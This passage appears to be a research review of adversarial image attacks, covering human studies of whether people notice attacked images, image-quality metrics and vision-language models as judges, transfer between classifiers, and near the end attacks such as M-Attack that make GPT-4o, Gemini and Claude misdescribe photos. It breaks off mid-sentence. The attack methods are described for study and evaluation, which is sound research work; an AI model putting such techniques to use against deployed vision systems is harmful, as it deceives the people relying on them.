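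*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks' resistance to attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or to activity in primate brains. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and average similarity to human behaviour at most 7%. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including tests of whether a network classifies objects by shape or by texture. The attacks were very weak, with budgets of at most one brightness level, so the results might differ for stronger attacks.

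*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) suggests one reason the link could be weak. Making a network more robust forces an attacker to use a stronger perturbation but doesn't restrict which parts of the image the attacker changes. The attack can still alter features people pay little attention to when they recognise an object.

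## Do people notice that the image was changed?

People who can't tell what a network detected in an image may still notice that someone has altered the image. Researchers often call their attacks natural or stealthy without testing the claim. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial* (2023) covers 20 papers that made such claims about attacks on physical objects. Eleven reported no supporting experiment, and the five that ran tests with people used very different methods.

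Some human studies are designed mainly to rank attacks. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), each participant saw 25 original photos and 25 images from each of three attacks, for two seconds each, and scored the artefacts from 1 to 5. The new attack's images looked less altered than those from the two older attacks, but the changes may still be easy to spot.

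People noticed the changes made by all six unrestricted attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested against SCOOTER's margin of 0.2 rating points. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models.

### Who took part and what they saw

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Candidates first had to pass a colour vision test, because many unrestricted attacks work by changing colours. They then read about common edits and had to pick the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited these practice images by hand in a photo editor, so the practice did not teach people to recognise any particular attack.

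Participants who passed rated 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". Fifty were real photos, 50 came from a single attack, and six were attention checks. Three checks were badly corrupted pictures, and the other three contained written instructions to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two or more checks was excluded. The program drew the images at random for each person, so a participant might not see both versions of the same photo.

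Of 599 people invited, 346 completed the study and passed every stage. They supplied 17,300 ratings of real photos and the same number of attacked ones. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a slider from −100 to +100 and 690 people per attack. Simulations using data from the three colour attacks later suggested that 50 people per attack were enough.

The 2,966 real photos came from ImageNet, with up to three per class. Each showed a single ImageNet object and had no watermark, filter or coloured frame. The attacked network also had to classify each photo correctly. This network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

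The colour attacks were untargeted and work as follows:

- SemAdv shifts hue and saturation but leaves the brightness alone, and makes up to 1,000 attempts.
- cAdv divides the photo into segments and gives a colourisation network hints about the colour of some of them. The attack changes the hints until the recoloured photo fools the classifier.
- NCF (Natural Color Fool) also divides the photo into segments, and recolours each one using colours that occur in a large collection of labelled scenes.

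The diffusion attacks were DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA.

### How close is close enough?

SCOOTER uses an equivalence test because a non-significant difference may only mean that a study was too small. Researchers often overlook this. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

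An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, and the data have to show otherwise. Let g be the average rating of the real photos minus that of the attacked ones, and s the standard error of g, which measures its uncertainty. With a margin of 0.2 and about 60 degrees of freedom, an attack passes if both of these hold:

(g + 0.2) / s > 1.67

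(g − 0.2) / s < −1.67

Together they mean that the 90% confidence interval, g ± 1.67s, lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes when researchers run this test alongside an ordinary test for a difference. The numbers here are invented:

| Gap g | Standard error s | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.16 | Equivalent, and no significant difference |
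| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Equivalent, although the difference is significant |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.47 to 0.73 | Different, and not equivalent |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.27 to 0.57 | Undetermined |

The difference in the last row is not significant on an ordinary test, but the true gap could easily be 0.5. A researcher who relied on that test alone might call the attack imperceptible.

The result depends on the margin, which Fazlija and colleagues based on how much ratings fluctuate. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each colour experiment. In the SemAdv experiment, real photos had an average rating of 0.921 overall, and the group averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114. The largest deviation from the overall average was therefore just under 0.2.

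Medical researchers sometimes choose a margin by asking what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, once their rating improves by 9 millimetres. The SCOOTER margin of 0.2 has no such connection to what viewers care about. It is also strict, at only a sixth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1.2.

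### Six attacks and their gaps

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real photos | Gap | Gap divided by the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 5.5 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 9.4 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 9.9 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 11.9 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 13.0 |
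| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 13.6 |

No attack came close to passing. Even if Fazlija and colleagues had used a margin of one full point on the scale, five times their actual margin, the gap for AdvPP would have been too large.

The averages are less informative about any single picture. AdvPP's images scored about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", and the real photos shown with them scored about halfway between "unsure" and "probably real". Many AdvPP images could therefore have passed as real. Far fewer of NCF's images could have, given their average of −1.69.

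Fazlija and colleagues expected newer and more complex attacks to be harder to notice. The diffusion attacks did better overall, but SemAdv, the oldest and simplest of the six, did better than DiffAttack and was nearly level with ACA. SemAdv's images got slightly higher ratings than ACA's, but ACA had a slightly smaller gap.

A small study can fail an equivalence test even when there is no difference, so failing one does not prove that a difference exists. For example, in a seventh experiment, fifty people rated images from GA-DMI-FSA, an attack computed on other networks and transferred to the robust ResNet-50. The attack worked on only 108 of the 2,966 photos. Ratings averaged −0.52 for the attacked images and 0.49 for the real ones, a gap of about 1.01.

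The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21, which is so large that no attack could have passed the test. Even a gap of zero would have given (0 − 0.2) / 0.21 ≈ −0.95, and passing required −1.67 or lower. The failed test therefore provides no information about GA-DMI-FSA. The evidence comes from the gap itself, whose 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, entirely above the 0.2 margin.

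The same reasoning applies to the six main attacks. The evidence that people notice the changes comes from the size of the gaps, which the p-values reflect, although Fazlija and colleagues present the failed tests themselves as statistically significant evidence. For the null hypothesis that real photos score more than 0.2 higher, all six p-values were 1.000 to three decimals. Swapping the two hypotheses in a one-sided test turns p into 1 − p, so values this close to 1 are strong evidence that the gaps exceed 0.2.

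### What gave the attacks away

Fazlija and colleagues describe a typical flaw for each attack:

- SemAdv tends to add a greyish tint, which is fairly subtle.
- cAdv leaves distinct patches of colour.
- NCF often puts strong colour over the whole image, such as an unrealistic red.
- DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background. This can leave surfaces unnaturally smooth or damage any writing in the picture.
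- AdvPP slightly sharpens edges and bends things in the background.
- ACA redraws the scene, with an oddly abstract main object and too little background detail.

NCF's failure is surprising because its colours come from real scenes. A colour that is common for walls may still look wrong on a particular wall, given the lighting and surrounding colours. NCF's changes are easy to name but often don't fit the picture, so they meet only half of the definition of semantic coherence.

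A new scene made by ACA could be entirely plausible, and viewers who never saw the original could not know that its content had changed. They seem to have noticed the quality of the drawing instead.

These descriptions come from the researchers. Participants gave only ratings, so the data don't show which flaws they reacted to. Asking people to click on whatever looked wrong would help separate visible artefacts from changes that are clean but out of place.

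### Was the test too hard?

The robust network may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than usual. Fazlija and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since attacks that succeed with small pixel changes are less interesting for a study of unrestricted attacks. They also noticed that the images looked worse than the examples in the original papers, and suggest that the network required stronger changes or that those papers printed their best examples.

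The robust network can't be the whole explanation. Fazlija and colleagues ran each attack with the settings its inventors used against an ordinary ResNet-50. ACA, for instance, took its usual ten steps within its usual limit on the latent code. A robust network can change the direction of those steps and probably makes more of them fail, but it can't lengthen them. To measure the robust network's effect, researchers would have to attack an ordinary ResNet-50 and show people the results. Fazlija and colleagues instead checked whether the existing images also fool other networks, which doesn't show how images made for those networks would look.

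A more serious concern is that participants were looking for edits. The listing included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. The instructions listed unnatural colouring, greyscale and unusually sharp edges as modifications, which match SemAdv's greyish tint and AdvPP's sharpened edges rather well. People also took almost seven seconds per image on average, longer than most would spend on a picture while scrolling.

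Subtracting the ratings of real photos corrects for general suspicion, because someone who distrusts everything will rate both kinds of image lower, but it does not correct for skill at finding flaws. The rating gaps therefore probably overstate how often an unsuspecting viewer would notice these attacks. They are more realistic for images that a moderator or forensic analyst examines.

The screening may also have selected people who are good at spotting edits. In the cAdv experiment, Fazlija and colleagues loosened the rule to include seven people who had spotted only four of the six practice edits. The gap shrank only from 2.59 to 2.54, which is reassuring, but seven people could hardly have changed it much.

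### The same photos, rated differently

The real photos came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating varied. It was between 0.92 and 1.03 in four experiments, 0.72 in the ACA experiment and 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment. The range across these six experiments, 0.44, is more than twice the margin. In the seventh experiment, the average was 0.49.

Chance is unlikely to explain AdvPP's lower figure. The simulated groups of 50 were drawn from only 61 or 74 people, so they overlapped heavily and varied less than new groups would. After a correction for this overlap, the average from 50 new people should have a standard error of roughly 0.06, while AdvPP's figure is almost 0.4 below the average of the four higher ones.

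Fazlija and colleagues think that subtler attacks made people doubt the real photos too. When half of the images have garish colours, an ordinary photo looks obviously real by comparison. Participants spent 8.3 to 8.4 seconds per image on AdvPP and ACA, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 seconds on the other four attacks, which supports this explanation.

Each gap is between ratings given by the same people in the same session, so it still shows that they could tell the two kinds of image apart. Comparisons between attacks are less reliable. Context affects ratings so much that the difference of 0.11 between SemAdv and ACA is too small to show which is harder to notice. Mixing images from all six attacks in one session would give a fairer ranking.

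People also saw a different set of photos for each attack. SCOOTER includes only images that fooled the network, so AdvPP's score is based on 241 images, while NCF fooled the network on more than 2,700. If AdvPP succeeds mainly on photos that need little change, that partly explains its lead. Comparing the attacks only on photos where all of them succeeded would remove this difference, but few photos would qualify because AdvPP's success rate is low.

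### Metrics as a substitute for viewers

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215 per attack, so an automatic measure that matched people's judgments would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight scores for each of six attacks and ranked the attacks on each score, giving five points to the best and none to the worst. NCF came first with 31 points out of 40, although people found it the easiest to spot. AdvPP, which people found the hardest to spot, came fifth with 17.

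Much of the problem lies with measures that compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet distance (the formula behind FID, here with features from a network called DINOv2) gave NCF the best score, 147, and AdvPP the worst, 1,865. The number of images in each set probably explains a large part of this. A Fréchet distance needs an estimate of how all the features vary together, and a small sample tends to make the distance too large. The order of the scores nearly follows the size of the sets:

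| Attack | Approximate number of attacked images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 |
| SemAdv | 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 |

The kernel distance compares the same features but does not depend systematically on sample size. It ranks SemAdv first, AdvPP second and NCF third. This order is closer to people's ratings, but it still places NCF's strongly coloured images above those from ACA and DiffAttack. DINOv2's features may respond more to shapes and objects than to colour, in which case recolouring a photo would hardly change them.

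Scores for single images did somewhat better. The best was TOPIQ, which measures quality by comparing each attacked image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues calculated its rank correlation with people's ratings, where 1 means both put the images in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA, 0.13 for NCF, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. No other metric did consistently better. SSIM, which many papers report, reached only 0.07 on SemAdv.

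Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations. People rated 1,839 NCF images, so each got fewer than two ratings on average. Even a perfect metric could not closely match such noisy averages. Most NCF images also scored near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict. But noise can't explain the result for AdvPP, whose images had about ten ratings each. TOPIQ evidently doesn't measure whatever made some AdvPP images look more real than others.

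### Vision-language models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, rate every image on the same scale. They turned the participants' instructions into a prompt and showed the model one image at a time. Rating a full set of 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave 95.8% of real photos a positive rating, with an average of 1.81. The table compares its results with people's:

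| Attack | Gap in people's ratings | Gap in GPT-4o's ratings | Attacked images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61.4% |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 | 94.7% |

The 29.5% for AdvPP understates how well GPT-4o distinguished these images from real photos. GPT-4o gave them an average of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. But GPT-4o also rated real photos much higher than people did, so the gap between its ratings for real photos and AdvPP images was slightly larger than people's. Its ranking of the attacks by this gap matches people's except for DiffAttack, where GPT-4o's gap was about the same as for NCF.

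GPT-4o is therefore more useful for ranking attacks than for deciding whether a particular image would fool anyone. It mostly errs by missing changes that people notice, so if it rates an attack's images as clearly modified, people will probably notice the changes too. Researchers still need to test the images it accepts, which included most of AdvPP's, with human viewers.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Recent tests of its successors use AI-generated and AI-edited photos instead of adversarial ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested eight general-purpose models on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photos:

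| Model | Fakes detected | Genuine photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% |

Most of these models share GPT-4o's tendency to trust what they see. They rarely accuse a genuine photo, but they miss many fakes.

The models caught some of the fakes with the help of clues, such as captions or related news, that an adversarial photo of a hen with slightly sharpened feathers would not offer. Kimi-K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. When Yu and colleagues cropped captions and other surroundings from 126 images, GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate on them fell from 61.9% to 34.1%.

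Small edits are especially hard to detect. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on photos in which an AI editor had changed one object or region. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random edited photo a higher score than a random authentic one, so random guessing would get 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model without special training, got 55.6%, and the best existing detector got 58.0%.

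Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small model on such edits and raised the AUC to 93.1%. The model had mostly learned to recognise traces that the editor leaves across the whole image, and its AUC was only 66.9% on versions of the same photos made by another editor. Even a perfect detector of this kind would be a poor substitute for a viewer, since people may see none of the traces it relies on. To replace SCOOTER's participants, a model has to detect the same changes they do and miss the same ones. Researchers could use the 34,600 published ratings to test this directly for any current model.

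### Ordinary noise for comparison

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how well people notice norm-bounded noise. They asked 330 people on Prolific to judge whether each of 50 images was perturbed. The images were ten photos of birds, each shown unaltered and attacked with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels per pixel value. Beforehand, participants saw one example with a budget of eight levels and one with a budget of one.

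People mostly missed the smallest perturbations. They noticed the change in most images with a budget of four levels and in more than 80% of those with a budget of eight. Many studies nonetheless treat eight levels as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that images changed this much may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks.

Their test was easier than SCOOTER in one way, because participants saw the same bird five times and could remember what it looked like without noise. It was also narrower, because participants only had to look for one kind of change. The test's detection rates therefore can't be converted into SCOOTER ratings.

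The robust ResNet-50 was trained against changes of up to four brightness levels, about the size at which most people began to notice noise. An attacker who wants to fool it with noise will therefore often need a visible amount. None of the six unrestricted attacks in SCOOTER avoided this problem, although such attacks are meant to make larger changes that look natural. Against an undefended ResNet-50, noise of at most one brightness level, which people almost always missed, cut accuracy on the bird photos from 73.7% to 0.15%.

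## Does coherence cost attack success?

When an attacker has the weights of an undefended classifier, making the perturbation coherent can hardly raise the success rate above that of faint noise, and there is a simple reason to expect it to weaken the attack. But that reason applies only to the model the attacker optimises against, and attackers often want to fool a different one.

### Why a constraint can hurt on one model and help on another

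The argument for a trade-off has three steps:

1. An attack searches a set S of allowed images for the one with the highest loss on the surrogate, the model that supplies the gradients.
2. Requiring coherence shrinks the search to a set C, and every image in C is also in S.
3. The highest loss in C therefore can't exceed the highest loss in S.

None of this applies to a second model, because the attacker never maximises that model's loss. Take three candidate changes to a photo, with invented losses:

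| Change | Coherent? | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine speckle | No | 9 | 1 |
| Broad shading | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| Slight tint | Yes | 1 | 1 |

An unconstrained attacker picks the speckle, which barely affects the target model. An attacker limited to coherent changes picks the shading, which produces a lower loss than the speckle on the surrogate but a higher one on the target. The constraint works like regularisation in training, which keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its data. The constraint helps only if it rules out changes that exploit quirks of the surrogate. If it also ruled out the shading, the attack would fail on both models.

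Even on the surrogate, coherence may reduce attack success less than the argument suggests. An attack succeeds whenever the label is wrong, so a lower maximum loss doesn't matter if C still contains a misclassified version of every photo. Real searches rarely find the maximum, and a constraint that makes the search easier can raise the loss they reach. Most coherent attacks also drop the pixel budget, so they can produce images that a norm-bounded attack can't. Comparing the two kinds of attack therefore mixes any drop in success from coherence with the gain from larger changes.

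### Smooth perturbations that transfer between architectures

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested whether a generative model's latent space helps transfer. Their attack, LTA, encodes a photo with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion and changes the code z to minimise

−E[loss(f(t(g(z))), y)] + λ · mean(max(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0))

Here g is the decoder, x′ = g(z) is the attacked image and f is the surrogate. E is an average over random transformations t, which resize and crop the image slightly so that the attack doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. The second term penalizes pixel changes larger than ε = 16 brightness levels. Every ten steps, the attack also blurs its change to the code.

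The table shows success rates on 1,000 photos with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA and GI-FGSM are pixel attacks, and DiffAttack is the diffusion attack that preserves a photo's layout.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Four other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 100.0% | 90.9% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 94.5% | 68.1% | 83.4% |
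| GI-FGSM | 100.0% | 62.9% | 29.6% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 92.7% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 51.1% |

P2FA beats LTA on networks of the same family as the surrogate but trails it by 18 points on transformers, which process images quite differently. This fits the regularisation argument that the constraint slightly reduces success on targets that share the surrogate's quirks and increases it on targets that don't. DiffAttack's success also drops far less between the two families than that of the pixel attacks. But its overall success is low, so working through a generative model is not enough for strong transfer.

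Shaar and colleagues attribute LTA's transfer to the smoothness of its perturbations. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different widths, to the perturbations for 100 photos. LTA's perturbations had more of their energy in the broadest waves than any other attack's. They argue that different architectures respond similarly to broad changes, while fine noise exploits one architecture.

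### Smoothness or size?

LTA also makes larger changes than the pixel attacks, which could explain much of its lead. The paper reports image quality as PSNR, which converts roughly to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value of about 20 levels for LTA and about 12 for P2FA.

LTA can exceed its limit of 16 levels because the penalty is weak. At the paper's setting of λ = 10, going ten levels over the limit at every pixel value adds 10 × 10/255 ≈ 0.39 to the objective. Cutting the probability of the true class by about a third offsets that increase. When the researchers varied the limit, ε, from 4 to 32 levels, average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, so the limit hardly restricts the attack.

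Their ablation, which also uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, shows how attack success and image quality change together. The last column is converted from PSNR in the same way.

| Version | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS | Typical change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode, no attack | 10.2% | 0.84 | 0.12 | 13 |
| Optimise the code only | 96.8% | 0.61 | 0.37 | 26 |
| Add transformations and pixel penalty | 98.2% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 26 |
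| Optimise the code and blur the change | 82.0% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 18 |
| Full LTA | 89.9% | 0.74 | 0.23 | 20 |

Blurring the perturbation improves the image but lowers attack success, from 97.8% with the weakest blur to 82.3% with the strongest. If smoothness were the main cause of transfer, success should rise with more blurring. Shaar and colleagues conclude that heavy blurring removes components the attack needs. But blurring also makes the perturbation smaller, and the ablation can't separate the effect of size from the effect of losing those components.

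Size may also explain LTA's best result, an average success of 98.4% with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The typical change was larger with this surrogate, at about 29 levels, and SSIM fell to 0.62. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that VGG-16 relies on simple features that other networks share. To isolate the effect of smoothness, researchers would have to compare smooth and speckled perturbations of the same size.

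### Structure does not hide a change

Shaar and colleagues call LTA's perturbations "spatially coherent", meaning that neighbouring pixels change together and the changes follow objects in the photo. This is weaker than semantic coherence, since a smooth blotch on a dog need not look like anything in the scene.

People noticed these changes about as often as they noticed ordinary noise. Eight participants viewed 50 images from each of four attacks and 50 clean images, one at a time, and judged whether each was original or modified.

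| Images | Judged original | Average attack success | Typical change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | – | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 51.1% | 17 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 52.2% | 13 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 89.9% | 20 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 83.4% | 12 |

Whether people notice a change depends more on what it looks like than on how smooth or large it is. Spatial structure evidently doesn't make a change unnoticeable, and neither does small size. DiffAttack's images differed more from the originals than those of either pixel attack, yet they looked far more natural.

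Naturalness and success trade off if an attacker who already uses the best available method must give up some success to gain naturalness. The choice between DiffAttack and LTA involves this trade-off. But GI-FGSM succeeds about as often as DiffAttack and is much easier to spot, while P2FA is both less successful and less natural than LTA. Many attacks are inefficient in this way, so a better method can improve both success and naturalness.

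Eight people are too few for precise rates, as Shaar and colleagues acknowledge. DiffAttack may also have done better because most of the other images in the test were visibly noisy or blotchy. It did much worse with SCOOTER's participants, who saw only its images and real photos, but those images came from an attack on a robust network.

### Turning up the strength of one attack

Varying the strength of a single attack avoids some of these problems because the method stays the same. InSUR, from *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, limits the distance between each image and its unattacked version. Doubling that limit raised average success from 52.3% to 75.9%, while the LPIPS distance between the two rose from 0.035 to 0.087.

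The choice of method made a bigger difference than the limit did. With ViT-B as the surrogate and ordinary ImageNet labels, InSUR succeeded 69.7% of the time at an LPIPS of 0.038. SD-NAE, an older diffusion attack, succeeded only 51.7% of the time, even though its images differed much more from their counterparts, with an LPIPS of 0.459.

Success also depends on what counts as an error. InSUR's success rate fell from 69.7% to 55.4%, at almost the same LPIPS, when errors within a broader category, such as mistaking one kind of boat for another, no longer counted. LPIPS also penalises changes that fit the scene, such as fog around a castle, so these results show that requiring similarity reduces success, but not necessarily that requiring coherence does.

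In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an attack that mimics ordinary damage to traffic signs. They trained a GAN on 2,272 damaged and 2,257 undamaged signs to add rust, dirt, cracks or faded paint to a clean sign. A style code controls the damage. The attack starts from a random code and tries 30 variations at a time, letting each number in the code vary by up to α times its size. With α = 0.5, a value of 2 can become anything from 1 to 3. The search keeps the variation that most lowers the classifier's confidence and raises α, from 0.1 up to 1.5, until the label changes.

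As the attack strength α rises, success goes up and SSIM goes down. Irshad and colleagues set the maximum α to reach about 98% success on their test set and used SSIM as a stand-in for realism, so they did not use people's judgements to choose the strength.

They then asked 32 people to rate realism from 1 to 5. Each person saw ten groups of images, each with a real sign and versions from three attacks. The success rates below are averages over eight classifiers on one of the paper's two sign collections.

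| Images | Mean realism | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Real signs | 4.17 | – |
| Wear and tear | 3.66 | 91.4% |
| Laser beams | 2.17 | 70.1% |
| Shadows | 1.66 | 81.4% |

The most realistic attack was also the most successful. The paper describes this attack's ratings as close to those of real signs, but the gap of 0.51 is two and a half times SCOOTER's margin, on a scale with the same number of steps. The statistical test shows only that ratings differed somewhere among the four kinds of image, not that worn signs and real signs are equivalent. The question also concerned realism, and a change such as rust can be obvious without making people suspect an attack.

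A more basic problem is that ordinary damage also confuses classifiers. The main comparison gives error rates for clean signs, between 2% and 17% on this collection, but not for signs with random, unoptimised damage. The transfer results suggest that the damage itself causes many of the errors. Attacks computed on six surrogates all fooled ResNet-18 between 24.8% and 27.7% of the time, and the choice of surrogate should matter more if the errors came mainly from optimising the damage against it. If the damage itself is the main cause, coherence would help this attack mostly because worn signs are hard to read.

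### Six attacks, two rankings

Fazlija and colleagues conclude from SCOOTER that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with how imperceptible it is. They don't give a coefficient for the six attacks. The calculation below is new, but it uses their published figures. It ranks the attacks by success rate and by the gap between people's ratings of real and attacked images:

| Attack | Rank by success (1 = highest) | Rank by gap (1 = most noticeable) | Difference d | d² |
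|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| ACA | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| cAdv | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SemAdv | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AdvPP | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n attacks is

1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 ≈ 0.71

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders are identical, so 0.71 means that the more successful attacks tended to be easier to notice, as expected if there is a trade-off. But with only six attacks, the correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. Random orders give a correlation at least as strong as 0.71, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Ranking the attacks by the average rating of their attacked images alone gives 0.83, which is also not significant.

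Adding GA-DMI-FSA, the transfer attack from the seventh experiment, would raise the correlation to 0.82, just above the 0.786 needed for seven attacks. It had both the lowest success rate and the smallest gap. But the other six attacks had direct access to the robust network and GA-DMI-FSA did not, so including it mixes two kinds of success. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off or rule one out, and a result that depends on adding a seventh is only slightly stronger. Each attack also ran at only one strength, so the ranking doesn't show what would happen if NCF's colours were milder.

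Fazlija and colleagues also looked for a link between imperceptibility and transfer within each attack. They counted how many of four undefended networks each image fooled and correlated the count with people's ratings of that image. The correlations ran from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. They conclude that fooling several networks and fooling people are largely separate goals.

That conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only modestly. About 92% of SemAdv's images fooled none of the four networks, which leaves little variation in attack success to correlate with the ratings. Noisy ratings also pull the correlations towards zero, as in the comparison with image metrics. DiffAttack's correlation is small but clearly negative (95% interval −0.21 to −0.10), so its more transferable images did look slightly more modified.

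The result differs when whole attacks are compared. ACA had the second-smallest rating gap, yet 53% of its images fooled all four networks, compared with 4% for NCF, whose changes are conspicuous. ACA redraws the entire scene, so poor redrawing may have caused some of the networks' errors.

### Perturbations that carry the target's meaning

Some researchers argue that perturbations with semantic content make stronger attacks. Their evidence comes from vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined earlier attacks that had failed on commercial models and found that the perturbations were spread almost uniformly and showed no clear detail. When these attacks failed, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 29% of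 cases, and Gemini 2.0 did so in 45% to 76%.

Their own attack, M-Attack, tries to make a model describe one photo as if it were another. Each step works as follows:

1. Cut a random crop, covering between half and all of the attacked photo, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Compute its feature vector with three CLIP models.
3. Change the pixels to bring that vector closer to the vector of the target photo, or of a crop from it.

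After 300 steps, details of the target have built up in many overlapping regions. An attack counts as successful if a language model gives the description of the attacked photo a similarity score above 0.3 with the description of the target. The pixel budget makes a large difference:

| Budget (levels) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
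| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The success criterion is lenient. At 16 levels, GPT-4o's descriptions contained all the target's keywords in only 13% of cases. The budget is also large, at twice the noise level that people usually noticed in Redgrave and Czajka's test.

M-Attack's perturbations are meaningful in the sense that people can read them. A faint bicycle spread over a photo of a lake may reveal the target, but it doesn't belong in the scene. AdvDiffVLM, an attack that uses a diffusion model to keep its images natural, succeeded at most 2% of the time on the same three models. These results are therefore evidence that readable content from the target helps an attack succeed, but little evidence that coherence does.

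The ablation shows that a constraint can help transfer. Matching the whole attacked photo to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models. Cropping the attacked photo reduced similarity on the surrogates but greatly improved transfer. Cropping the target hardly mattered, while using one CLIP model instead of three cut success by about 40%.

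The gain may not come from meaning, however. Rotating or shifting the attacked photo at each step also worked fairly well, whereas changing its colours did not. All the transformations that worked move the pixels, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment can't survive them. Readable detail may be what remains once such patterns are gone, as it emerged when Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations over many networks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use similar crops in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* and credit them partly with reducing "overfitting to a single view". Li and colleagues judged the detail in M-Attack's perturbations from magnified pictures. A test with people could show whether more readable perturbations transfer better than less readable ones made in the same way.

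Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested M-Attack on current models and found a weakness in its gradients. Even when two successive crops overlapped heavily, their gradients were almost unrelated. Their improved version averages the gradients of K = 10 crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the parts specific to each crop, the variance of the average is at most

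σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρ·σ²

With ρ = 0, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth. With ρ = 0.1, they cut it only to 19%. The new version also adds two photos similar to the target, so that the attack aims at a subject and not at one particular picture of it. With a budget of 16 levels and 100 pairs of photos, the success rates were:

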